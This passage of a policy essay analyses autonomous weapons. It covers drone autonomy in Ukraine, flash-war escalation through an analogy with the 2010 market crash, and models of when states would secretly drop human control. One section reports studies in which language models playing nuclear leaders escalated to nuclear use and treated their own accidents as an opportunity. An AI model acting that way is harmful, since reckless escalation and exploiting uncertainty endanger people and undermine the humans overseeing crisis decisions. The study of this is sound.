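Ukrainian accounts differ partly because they concern different decisions. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, a newsletter article from the company DeepLearning.AI, quotes an officer describing small groups of drones that coordinate their own attacks: "You set the target and they do the rest." The officer trusts the software a great deal, but a person still chooses the target.

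Yurii Fedorenko, who commands the 429th drone brigade, told the Ukrainian channel 24 Kanal in October 2026 that it is an illusion to think drones can fight without infantry. He expects people to determine the course of war for at least the next five to ten years. He complained that propaganda had made drones seem to build and repair themselves and then carry out the strike. This is a good argument against expecting an army of machines, but it has little bearing on whether a drone that people have built, charged and launched should choose its own target.

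Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, worries about the consequences. "Humanity is losing control, in my opinion, however subjective it may be," he told The Daily Telegraph, as reported in TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*. He did not claim the weapons were ineffective. In the same period he called drones a plague but acknowledged how well they had helped blockade Crimea from a distance.

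Others think the change is unavoidable. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua wrote in the headline of an October 2026 interview with Maksym Savanevskyi on AI-guided drones that their development could not be stopped. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defence, says of the Russian drones that "machines are making decisions to strike".

Such statements are rather weak evidence of military value. None includes a hit rate for drones that choose their own targets. At the United Nations, Ukraine supports a human role in the use of force, so an officer who promises to keep one may be repeating policy. People who sell or promote drones have reasons to exaggerate. Doubts that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Swarmer's chief executive, for example, sells drone software but does not trust it to judge whether a target matters. The Chinese military's doubts about its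 own plans are valuable for the same reason.

### Would heavy losses overcome distrust?

This caution may be temporary. Scharre compares it to the cavalry's lack of enthusiasm for tanks, and expects what works on the battlefield to prevail. An army that is losing people quickly may also accept errors it would reject in peacetime.

Ukraine is under this kind of pressure. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece, reports that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week after Russia's Rubicon unit began hunting them. The article puts frontline units at 50 to 60% of authorised strength, and some at 30%. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield".

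But an operator can leave the battlefield and still make the decision. Fedorov's near-term goal was to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, with full autonomy as the eventual aim. Ukraine has also used ground robots this way. In late 2025, armed robots held frontline positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe places and reloaded them every 48 hours. Heavy losses are therefore first a reason for longer and more reliable control links. They are a reason for full autonomy where such links can't survive, which is also where jamming makes autonomy most useful.

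The Cipher Brief also argues that the number of targets is overwhelming the people who check them. It cites Avengers, a Ukrainian system that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera footage. Checking each one for ten minutes would take 2,000 hours, or the working week of 50 people, whom an army of Ukraine's size can spare. The total volume therefore does not require a machine to decide, though the checks may still be poor because the work arrives in bursts and tired people approve targets too easily.

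The pressure to use autonomous weapons is harder to resist in air defence. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can attack incoming drones without a person approving each one. The Cipher Brief argues that insisting on approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptors act under rules set in advance. Distrust is probably easiest to overcome here because drones have nobody on board. Hitting a friendly one by mistake usually costs only money, although falling wreckage can hurt people.

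Familiarity with a weapon is a less reliable way to overcome distrust than it seems. Training led Patriot crews to trust their system too much, and they lost the authority to fire after two wrongful shootdowns. Trust can therefore grow without the weapon improving, and a single accident can destroy that trust even if the weapon is still useful on balance.

Political pressure, like losses, can lead militaries to adopt more autonomy. The White House's June 2026 memorandum also requires the Pentagon to review its autonomy directive every year to keep up with rapidly changing technology, according to CSIS. But American purchases so far suggest more caution. The Air Force is buying combat drones whose software can carry out most of an attack, but a person still authorises each weapon release.

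Armies could abandon that caution without buying new weapons. In Small Wars Journal, Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, points out that a software update can greatly expand what a weapon does within a week, while military rules are written for equipment that stays much the same for years. He expects that commanders in a hard war may come to see removing the human as a practical necessity, and do it before anyone senior has approved. If that happens, what armies buy will be a poor guide to what they are willing to use.

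### Restraint without a rule

Commanders' restraint is the best evidence that a weapon has low military value when nothing else could explain the restraint. TASM comes fairly close to meeting that condition, because the navy owned the missile and the known complaints were about what it hit. Ukraine's ten-drone test of 2024 does not meet it. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes the test as a one-off, but Ukraine's ban on autonomous attacks on people could also explain why it stopped.

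Law or ethics is the main reason a weapon is held back when it has performed well in realistic conditions and commanders want it, but a rule still keeps it out of use. None of the four weapons clearly fits this description. Brimstone came closest, but its rules forbade something the missile did badly.

Russia provides a better test, because its government seems to face few consequences for wrongful attacks. It reportedly began AI-guided test flights of the cheap Molniya drone in May 2026, after months of trials in which the V2U drone chose its own targets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Getting the Jetson Orin computers shouldn't be a serious obstacle. Some versions cost $249, and American export controls on data-centre AI chips do not cover them. Nvidia says they are not available in Russia, but many resellers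 offer used ones. One from a Russian cruise missile was marked as made in March 2025, according to The Insider.

If software that picks its own targets greatly increased useful hits, Russia would have good reason to put it on most of its Molniya drones. If Russia keeps testing the software for another year or two and still fits it to only a few, the most likely explanation will be that it doesn't work well enough, since scruples are unlikely to be the reason. Widespread use would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the drones hit more, or only that Russia had run short of pilots and would accept fewer hits per drone.

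Ukraine is trying to make the software less useful. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks so that a drone's camera won't recognise the tanks.

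## Could fast autonomous forces start a war nobody chose?

Commanders can hold back only their own weapons. When two fast autonomous forces face each other, an error by one can draw automatic fire from the other, and both may suffer losses before anyone can intervene.

Fighting that starts or escalates in this way is known as a flash war. Paul Scharre warned of it in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). He accepts that faster reactions are an advantage in battle, but thinks accidents could make a conflict spiral out of control. He compares the risk to the stock market, where trading programs have sent prices tumbling within minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too quickly, but Scharre points out that battlefields have none. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* now lists flash wars among the standard predictions about military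 AI.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

The official account of the best-known crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and stock markets. According to its summary, reprinted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), traders were already nervous that afternoon because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

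The company had set the program to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, which created a feedback loop. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute, so the program's target for the next is 9,000. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, then start passing the same contracts among themselves. If this doubles the volume, the target rises to 18,000, even though no new buyers have appeared.

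High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts the program was selling, then began selling them to reduce their holdings, and the program sold faster as volume rose. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The E-mini fell 1.7% in about that time and more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The main stock indices, already down over 4% since the previous day, dropped another 5 to 6% within minutes.

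At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that during such a pause traders can submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through, and an auction then sets the reopening price. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the selling program kept running until about 2:51.

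The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, though prices may have fallen far enough to attract buyers anyway. An official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after a big news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

Individual shares fared worse that afternoon. Many firms' programs had their own safety limits and stopped trading when prices fell too fast, and a significant number of firms then left the market. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. The exchange's pause had stopped buyers and sellers together, but a firm that paused by itself removed a buyer while the sellers remained.

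### What armies share with stock exchanges

A crash like this can happen without a malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices collapsed, and the selling program was following its rule. Testing each program alone might have found nothing wrong, because the trouble came from how the programs interacted. Two hostile armies are in a worse position, since they keep their software secret from each other and cannot test how their systems would interact.

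Armies could misread signals in a similar way. The selling program responded to heavy trading as if it meant the market could absorb more sales. A weapon might respond to heavy fire as if it meant a planned attack, even when most of the fire is a reply to its own side's shots.

Other features of the market don't carry over to war. Traders who buy at absurdly low prices expect to make money, and their buying helps to end a crash, but a patrol gets no such reward for holding its fire. The exchanges also agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at wildly wrong prices, whereas the sinking of a ship can't be undone. Armies are safer in one respect, because a missile takes much longer to reach its target than a sell order takes to reach an exchange.

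The most important difference is that no shared authority can halt both armies. After the crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges to limit how far a share's price could move before trading paused. The new circuit breakers stopped trading in a share across all American markets, according to another reprint of official text, *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010). Traders have to obey because they can't trade without the exchanges. A navy can order its own ships to cease fire, but it can't make the other side stop.

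### Two patrols and a flash of sunlight

Suppose two hostile states each have a patrol of ten robot boats, and the patrols are 3 km apart. Each boat carries four missiles, which fly at 300 metres per second and so take ten seconds to cross the gap. Both navies have set their boats to return fire at once. When the software detects a launch, the two nearest boats each fire one missile at the boat that launched.

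- At 0 seconds, sunlight flashes off the water beside one of patrol B's boats. The software on one of patrol A's boats classifies the flash as a launch. The other boats miss it, so only one missile goes out in reply, at 1 second.
- At 2 seconds, patrol B answers this real launch with two missiles.
- At 3 seconds, patrol A answers with four, and at 4 seconds patrol B answers with eight.
- At 5 seconds, patrol A fires 16, which brings the total to 31.
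- By 7 seconds, both patrols have fired everything they have, 80 missiles in all.
- At 11 seconds, the first missile arrives.

Each side's supervisor needs ten seconds to understand the screen and press a button, which is too slow to stop any launch. Afterwards, patrol A's records show that B fired first, while patrol B's records correctly show that A did. A's government may still sincerely believe its own records.

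The outcome depends on *r*, the number of missiles fired in reply to each launch. If *r* is above 1, the exchange grows until ammunition or targets run out. If *r* is below 1, the exchange ends after an average of 1/(1 − *r*) launches in total, or two launches if *r* is 0.5. In this example *r* is 2, because two boats answer every launch. If the rule let only one boat answer, *r* would fall to 1 and the patrols would exchange about one missile a second.

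The example is deliberately extreme, and a sensible navy would not write such a rule. But a rare false detection becomes likely when enough patrols are at sea. Suppose a state keeps 100 patrols near an enemy's patrols all year, for a total of 876,000 patrol-hours. If each patrol's software has one false detection every 100,000 hours, the state can expect about nine a year. If a person reviews the detections and rejects nine out of ten false ones, about one a year remains. A crew watching from far away may catch fewer. Remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the link works, according to a Breaking Defense article about a wargame set in the South China Sea.

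### A wargame with autonomous settings

RAND tested the idea with human players. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every side had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Huh Wong, the lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at the same speed.

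RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports that in a wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, meaning that the players' deliberate actions took the conflict further than they had intended. The players could choose how autonomously their systems operated, and they changed these settings to show resolve. This may be the most useful finding, because a government that wants to show resolve has a reason to switch to automatic fire in the middle of a crisis, when a false detection is most dangerous.

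The study also suggests that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. Software could mistake a ship turning away to show restraint for one moving into a better firing position.

RAND calls the report exploratory, which seems right. A wargame can show what experienced people might do with a new weapon, but it can't measure how often real weapons would start a fight. A tabletop game doesn't run real control software, so its designers have to decide how the machines behave, and that partly determines whether the machines escalate.

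### Language models as heads of state

Newer studies replace the human players with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both players announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

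At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After a player took a nuclear step, which could be just a threat, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The rule about accidents most closely resembles a flash war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the player had chosen. Only that player learned that it was an accident. The opponent saw just the action, much as patrol B saw only a real missile. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. But GPT-5.2 had already chosen a very severe step both times (a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other), so neither accident turned a peaceful situation into a war.

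The models' choices also depended heavily on the circumstances. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one, because it became much more willing to escalate when time was running out. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effects of other features of the scenarios, because there were only 21 games and the deadlines were built into particular scenarios.

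*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected far more answers, about 380,000 from eight models. In its 76 escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts.

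*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same crisis over an invented resource called "oranium" and changed only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English.

In an earlier experiment, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024, *Human vs. Machine*) presented a crisis between the United States and China to 107 national security experts and to players simulated by AI models. In the crisis, a weapon in automatic mode misfires and causes Chinese casualties. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', according to Jensen and colleagues, and changed with the details of the scenario.

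These are good reasons not to let a language model advise a president without close supervision, but they have little bearing on the software in a patrol boat. That software compares sensor readings with stored patterns and follows a firing rule. It doesn't weigh national prestige or reason about an enemy leader's character, and if it starts a fight, the likely cause is a bad reading or a bad rule. A navy can set a limit of two missiles in code, whereas a language model's restraint can vary with the wording of a prompt. Payne's game also doesn't test machine speed, since both players move at the same time each turn and neither can gain by deciding faster.

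### Missiles take time, and so do wars

The main objection to the flash war argument is that the speed of most escalation is limited by the time it takes to move weapons and troops, not the time it takes to make decisions. Suppose the government behind patrol A wants to punish patrol B's home port, 500 km away. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second would take 33 minutes to arrive. An invasion needs ships, fuel and soldiers, which take days or weeks to assemble. Leaders therefore have time to telephone each other after the clash at sea, before it becomes a war.

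Governments have often used the time after an incident to avoid war. In July 1988 an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board, but the two countries did not go to full-scale war. Leaders who want to avoid a war can accept an apology or an implausible excuse, or wait.

Supporters of the argument can reply that a fast clash changes the situation leaders face when they make their slower decisions. Before the flash of sunlight, neither government had a reason to attack. Twenty seconds later, each has burning boats and records indicating that the other side was at fault. If the boats had crews, each government also faces families demanding a response. The leaders speak by telephone only after the losses, and each may suspect that the other is lying.

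A slow missile's flight time gives the target's owner 33 minutes to take cover, but it lets the attacker call off the strike only if the missile has a working link for aborting it. If a coastal battery is set to fire whenever a patrol comes under attack, the missile is already in the air by the time leaders start making calls.

Clashes between computer networks could spread faster still, because nothing has to fly to a target. A program might answer an intrusion by shutting down the computers it came from. But the attacker might have routed the intrusion through computers at a hospital in a third country, or at an early-warning centre. If the program shut down the centre's computers, its operators could no longer watch for incoming aircraft and missiles. They would not know whether a program had made a mistake or an attack had begun, and might put slower and much more dangerous forces on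 alert.

So the objection succeeds against the idea that machines could fight a large war from beginning to end before anyone noticed. It is much weaker against the possibility that machines start a clash nobody chose and people then choose war over humiliation.

### The fear of being struck first

Fast forces could also make people more willing to start a war on purpose. Altmann and Sauer argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that interaction between opposing autonomous weapons could escalate by itself, and that swarms could increase the pressure to attack first. A swarm still on the ground when the enemy's swarm arrives may be destroyed before it can take off. Horowitz, in *When Speed Kills* (2019), links this pressure to the fear of losing quickly, since a state that expects to lose within hours has less reason to wait.

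Suppose a state loses *a* if it strikes first, *b* if the enemy does, and nothing if neither attacks. Striking first then has the lower expected loss when the chance that the enemy is about to attack is greater than *a*/*b*. If *a* is 80 and *b* is 100, the state should wait unless it is more than 80% sure of an attack. If fast weapons destroy so much in a surprise attack that *a* falls to 40, the threshold falls to 40%. Each side knows the other can make the same calculation, which makes each more afraid of the other.

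Nuclear weapons can keep the threshold high. If a country has a second-strike capability, such as missile submarines that will survive any surprise attack and can strike back, attacking it first saves the attacker very little, so *a* stays close to *b*. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that the effect of AI on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. First-strike pressure is therefore probably more dangerous between states without such forces, or in a limited war in which neither side believes the other would use them.

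Automation may also appeal to leaders who want their threats believed. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz that found nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. Players in RAND's game similarly used autonomous settings to show resolve. But such a threat is more credible only because the leader may be unable to stop it, which also makes an accident harder to stop.

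### Ways to limit automatic fire

The simplest remedy is a firing limit. If each patrol could fire only two missiles before a person had to approve more, the flash of sunlight would lead to four launches instead of 80. But a patrol facing a real attack by 20 boats would also have to stop after two missiles and wait for approval.

A better limit would allow automatic defence but not automatic retaliation. Shooting down an incoming missile may have to happen within seconds, but sinking the boat that launched it usually doesn't. If patrol A's software could fire automatically only at objects in the air, it would have found no target near the flash of sunlight, or at worst wasted an interceptor. This isn't entirely safe, because the other patrol might mistake the interceptor for an attack, and a boat left afloat can fire again. But it would keep most of the benefit of automatic defence while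 removing the rule that made the exchange grow.

Waiting briefly before firing can remove many false detections, because a flash of sunlight soon disappears while a real missile keeps coming. If half of the remaining false detections disappear every three seconds, a six-second wait removes three-quarters of them. That wait uses a fifth of the available time for a ship with 30 seconds before a fast missile hits, but only 3% for a ship with 200 seconds before a small boat arrives. Delays therefore use little of the available time in the same situations where removing the human decision gains little.

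Keeping forces farther apart has much the same effect. If the patrols stayed 30 km apart instead of 3 km, their missiles would take 100 seconds to arrive, and people could check a detection before they had to respond. Two hostile states could agree on such a gap without revealing any software, and each could see with its own radar whether the other was respecting it.

A hotline can't stop a seven-second exchange of fire, but it might stop the retaliation. However, a government planning further attacks would also call to say the first was an accident. In Payne's game, models sometimes treated their own accidents as an opportunity, reasoning that the opponent would now consider them dangerously unpredictable. A call claiming an accident is more believable if the boats have already stopped firing and turned back.

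None of this fully replaces the exchange's five-second pause, which applied to everyone. Two governments could agree that all their patrols will hold fire for 30 seconds after a first exchange of fire. But each would fear that the other had secretly kept automatic fire on, and would have only those 30 seconds to find out. Limits that a state would want even if its enemy had none, such as allowing automatic fire only against incoming missiles, are more likely to last.

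### What the faster side pays

A war costs even the winner a great deal, so a faster force can make its owner worse off if it makes war more likely. Let *π* be the chance of war in a given year without full autonomy, *L* the state's losses if war comes, *s* the losses that full autonomy would save, and *x* the amount by which it raises the yearly chance of war. Ignoring everything else, full autonomy lowers the state's expected losses only if

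*x* < *πs*/(*L* − *s*).

If the chance of war is 2% a year and full autonomy would save a tenth of the losses, *x* has to stay below about 0.22 percentage points. If it would save half, *x* can be as high as 2 points, where the doubled chance of war cancels out the savings.

The example of the 100 patrols shows how easily *x* could exceed the lower limit. Removing the human check added about eight clashes a year. If a tenth of the losses are saved, the state gains overall only if fewer than about one clash in 3,500 leads to war, and that limit rises to about one in 400 if half are saved. Nobody knows what share of clashes would lead to war, and past incidents are a poor guide because they didn't involve two automated forces firing at each other.

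Autonomous weapons could also lower *x*, the chance of war, by deterring an enemy from attacking. The state would then benefit from a lower chance of war as well as from any advantage in fighting one. RAND's suggestion that crewed forces may deter better is some evidence against this, but a single exploratory game can't settle the question.

A country already fighting for its survival avoids most of this risk because its war has already begun. It could still draw in another country by mistake, but Ukraine has much less to fear from a flash war than two navies patrolling the same strait in peacetime. Those navies could require a human decision to fire in peacetime and switch to automatic fire once a war starts. That policy is hardest to keep during a crisis, before any war has started, when each side is tempted to switch early because it suspects that the other already has.

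## How large must the advantage be before a state breaks a promise of human control?

A navy that promises to have people approve every attack, then secretly switches its boats to automatic fire in a crisis, presumably expects to gain more than it loses by breaking the promise. Simple arithmetic shows how large the gain has to be.

### When cheating pays

The model below is only an illustration with invented numbers. It covers a single period, in which a state either keeps its promise or secretly removes the human decision. Some letters had different meanings in earlier formulas.

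- *a* is the advantage of full autonomy.
- *d* is the chance that others detect the breach.
- *L* is what the state loses if they do, for instance through sanctions or the departure of an ally.
- *e* is the cost of the added errors.
- *r* is the cost of the added risk of escalation.

If nobody finds out, the state keeps *a*. If somebody does, the state has to restore the human decision, so it loses *a* and suffers *L* as well. It pays *e* and *r* either way, because a drone that hits a bus does the same harm whether or not anyone learns that software chose the bus. On average, the state gains

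(1 − *d*)*a* − *dL* − *e* − *r*.

Cheating pays when this is above zero, which means that *a* has to exceed the break-even advantage:

(*dL* + *e* + *r*)/(1 − *d*).

One unit is the value of one extra hit per hundred drones. If *d* is 10%, *L* is 20, *e* is 3 and *r* is 2, the break-even advantage is 7/0.9, or about 7.8. In the earlier comparison of imaginary forces, the fully autonomous force C scored five more hits per hundred drones than force B, in which a human decides. That is less than 7.8, so at these values a state with force B would keep its promise. The state would break its promise under very heavy jamming, where full autonomy might add 30 hits.

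The break-even advantage for other values of *d* and *L*, with *e* and *r* unchanged, is as follows:

| Chance of detection | *L* = 5 | *L* = 20 | *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 6.1 | 7.8 | 16.7 |
| 25% | 8.3 | 13.3 | 40 |
| 50% | 15 | 30 | 110 |

A harsh penalty doesn't deter cheating if nobody can detect the breach. But with a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of 100, a state could never come out ahead by cheating, because no force can gain more than 100 hits per hundred drones.

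The table covers a state that removes the human decision from every drone, but a state could break its promise on only some of them. Suppose all five of force C's extra hits come from the ten drones in a hundred that lose their radio link before anyone can mark a target. The state could let software choose targets on only those ten flights and keep people in charge of the rest. If errors and escalation risk also fall to a tenth, *e* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.2, and the break-even advantage drops from 7.8 to 2.8. The state still gains five hits, so breaking the promise is now to its advantage. A promise of human control is therefore weakest for drones that lose their links, even if the average advantage across all drones is small.

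### Who would notice?

Nuclear inspectors can often count or measure what a treaty limits. Moscow once had two missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside, and a 1987 treaty with the United States banned only the SS-20. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. They find no comparable method for AI. Researchers are trying to understand how neural networks work internally, but their techniques don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

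Human control is even harder to verify when a weapon's autonomy depends on a setting. An inspector could examine every part of a Phalanx gun without learning whether its crew will choose manual or automatic mode.

Wreckage can hold some clues about whether a human chose the target. Investigators suspected Russia's V2U drones of choosing their own targets partly because the later ones carried no modem. But a state that wanted to hide a breach could leave the modem in and not use it. An attack on a moving truck deep inside a jammed area is suspicious too, though an operator might have marked the truck just before the link failed.

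Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. The press still disagreed about the basic facts of the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in November 2026, four months after it happened. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cited a report by the German news agency DPA that experts saw no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. In the same week, the French agency AFP wrote that Russia had reportedly killed people with fully autonomous drones. If experts who have the drone's computer can't determine how far people were involved, *d* is probably low for most attacks.

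Insiders may be more likely than wreckage to expose a breach. Programmers write the software, soldiers load it, and some of them talk. A Ukrainian developer described the test of ten drones near Chasiv Yar about two years after it supposedly took place. But Kyiv has not confirmed his account, which shows that a leak may prove little.

States could agree to let each other inspect the software. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states seldom agree to such monitoring. It has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security, and often no level of monitoring does both.

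This trade-off is particularly bad for targeting software. Russian crews had to guess which stripes would confuse a Ukrainian drone, but an army that had seen the drone's code could test thousands of paint schemes on a computer and use the best one. An enemy would learn much less about how to stop a missile from a neutron count. Inspectors could instead ask for records of who approved each attack, which would reveal less than the code, but the state under inspection writes those records.

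Coe and Vaynman examine why states make so few arms control agreements, while the break-even model describes when a state would break one. The two questions are connected because a government that expects its rival to cheat has little reason to sign.

### What holds a promise that nobody can check

If *d* is zero, the break-even advantage is *e* + *r*, or 5 in the example. Only the drawbacks for the state itself then hold it back, and they would do so without any promise. In 2003, American commanders barred the US Army's Patriot batteries from firing without specific permission because the system had killed friendly airmen, not because a treaty required it. An unverifiable promise may therefore appear to work for years without changing what the state does.

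Better AI lowers both *e* and *r*. If more reliable recognition cuts *e* from 3 to 1 and fewer false detections cut *r* from 2 to 1, the break-even advantage falls from 5 to 2. A state that gains four hits per hundred drones from full autonomy would then break a promise it would have kept before, even though its advantage has not grown.

*r* will probably fall more slowly than *e*, because programs that work as designed can still interact badly, as they did in the 2010 stock market crash. For example, two perfectly accurate patrols could escalate a single real shot into a battle.

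AI also changes *a*, the advantage, but in a less clear direction. Terminal guidance gave forces that keep a human decision most of the benefit of autonomy, so they have less to gain by cheating. But faster planning makes a ten-minute human review a larger share of the whole cycle, which increases the gain from removing it. The argument that progress in AI will undermine human control is therefore good when it rests on costs and much weaker when it rests on the advantage.

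### Fear that the rival has already cheated

Besides weighing its own gains and losses, a state may worry that its rival is already cheating. If breaches are hard to detect, it cannot easily rule this out.

Suppose a state puts the chance that its rival has cheated at *p*, and believes that matching a cheating rival would bring *m* units on top of the ordinary advantage *a*, perhaps because the rival's drones would otherwise always fire first. Cheating then pays if

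(1 − *d*)(*a* + *pm*) > *dL* + *e* + *r*.

If *a* is only 4 and the other values match the main example, the state keeps its promise as long as it trusts its rival. But if it believes *m* is 10, it will cheat once it thinks its rival is more than 38% likely to cheat. The penalty may also be smaller for a state that can claim the other side cheated first. If *L* falls from 20 to 5, that threshold drops to 21%.

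A state could break its promise even if both numbers were wrong. The rival may have kept its promise, and *m* may be close to zero because jammers, nets and more interceptors would protect the state at least as well as software that chooses targets. In the late 1950s, American officials feared a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that turned out not to exist. Satellites and spies eventually corrected that mistake because missiles can be counted. A mistake about a rival's drones would be harder to correct, because nobody can photograph a setting in their software.

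The fear also reinforces itself. Each government knows that the other can make the same calculation, so each has to consider whether the other is suspicious enough to cheat. A government that doesn't otherwise want full autonomy might still adopt it for this reason.

American officials already reason partly along these lines. SecurityWeek reports that the Pentagon wants its drones and undersea craft to act more independently partly because China might take the same step. That possibility is enough for the argument. Chinese military writers have many doubts about such weapons, but American planners can't be sure that those doubts will stop China from adopting them.

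Openness could reduce the suspicion. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control in AI and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through transparency and cooperation without setting limits. Two navies might tell each other which of their weapons have an automatic mode and when crews may use it. That would help with misunderstandings, but it wouldn't reassure a government that expects the other side to lie.

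### Keeping the promise until the war starts

A state that secretly builds a banned missile needs factories, test launches and storage sites, all of which satellites might detect years before a war. But a state may only need to change a setting or load a new file to remove the human decision from a drone that already recognises and follows targets. It can therefore wait until a war starts to break its promise.

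A government that weighs gains against risks will usually do better to keep the promise until a war starts. In peacetime it has nobody to attack, so full autonomy gains it very little, and each year brings another chance of being found out. If that chance is 10% a year, the state has only a 35% chance of keeping the secret for ten years. Once a war starts, full autonomy gives it a usable military advantage, and the likely penalties shrink. The enemy is already fighting it and can do little more to punish it, and allies who need its help are unlikely to punish it for changing its weapons' software to remove human control.

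If a state waits, its software will never have chosen a target outside a simulator, so it will probably make more errors, which raises *e*. But the state can do much of the testing without breaking its promise. During exercises, people could make every decision while the software only records what it would have attacked. By comparing those records with the people's decisions, the state would learn where the software disagrees with its operators, but not how it copes with an enemy's decoys.

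A government might not make the decision itself. Gerald Mako expects commanders in a hard war to act before anyone senior has approved. If he is right, officers under fire would weigh *a* against *e*, and losing a distant ally's goodwill would hardly matter to them.

### The submarine rules of 1936

Submarine warfare offers a similar case. In November 1936 the main naval powers, including the United States, Britain and Japan, reaffirmed in London that submarines had to follow the same rules as surface warships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats on the open sea generally did not count as safe. Germany accepted these rules within weeks.

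Obeying the rules was dangerous for a submarine and often impossible. It had to surface, where a single gun on the merchant ship could sink it, and this gave the ship's radio operator time to call for help. It also had hardly any room for the people it was supposed to rescue. The rules took away the submarine's main strength, the ability to attack without warning.

On December 7, 1941, within hours of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered it to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". The order allowed American submarines to sink merchant ships without warning, breaking a promise that had been easy for the United States to keep in peacetime. To break it, the Navy needed only to change its submarines' orders. Joel Holwitt's history of the decision, *"Execute Against Japan"* (2009), shows that naval planners had prepared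 for it before the attack.

This breach was open, unlike the one in the model. The Japanese found out as soon as their merchant ships began to sink without warning, and the American submarines went on sinking them. The model assumes that a state loses its advantage when others catch it, which is reasonable in peacetime but not in a war against the only country that would object. For an open breach, the condition is simply

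*a* > *L* + *e* + *r*.

Here *a* was very large, and *L* turned out to be tiny. When every major power breaks a rule, none is in a good position to punish the others. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules but did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because the American navy had fought the same way in the Pacific.

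The precedent is strong evidence that states will drop a rule that makes an important weapon nearly useless, but much weaker evidence that they will drop one that means a few fewer hits per hundred drones. American leaders also had the excuse of a surprise attack, and German submarines had been sinking merchant ships without warning for two years.

Poison gas is a counterexample. A 1925 treaty banned its use, and Germany and the Western Allies did not use it on each other's troops in the Second World War, though both sides kept large stocks. Gas offered only a modest advantage against soldiers with masks, and the other side could retaliate in kind at once. The threat of retaliation deterred its use because a gas attack is unmistakable, whereas an army might not know for months that the drones attacking it had no human operator.

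### A company asks the Pentagon to rule it out

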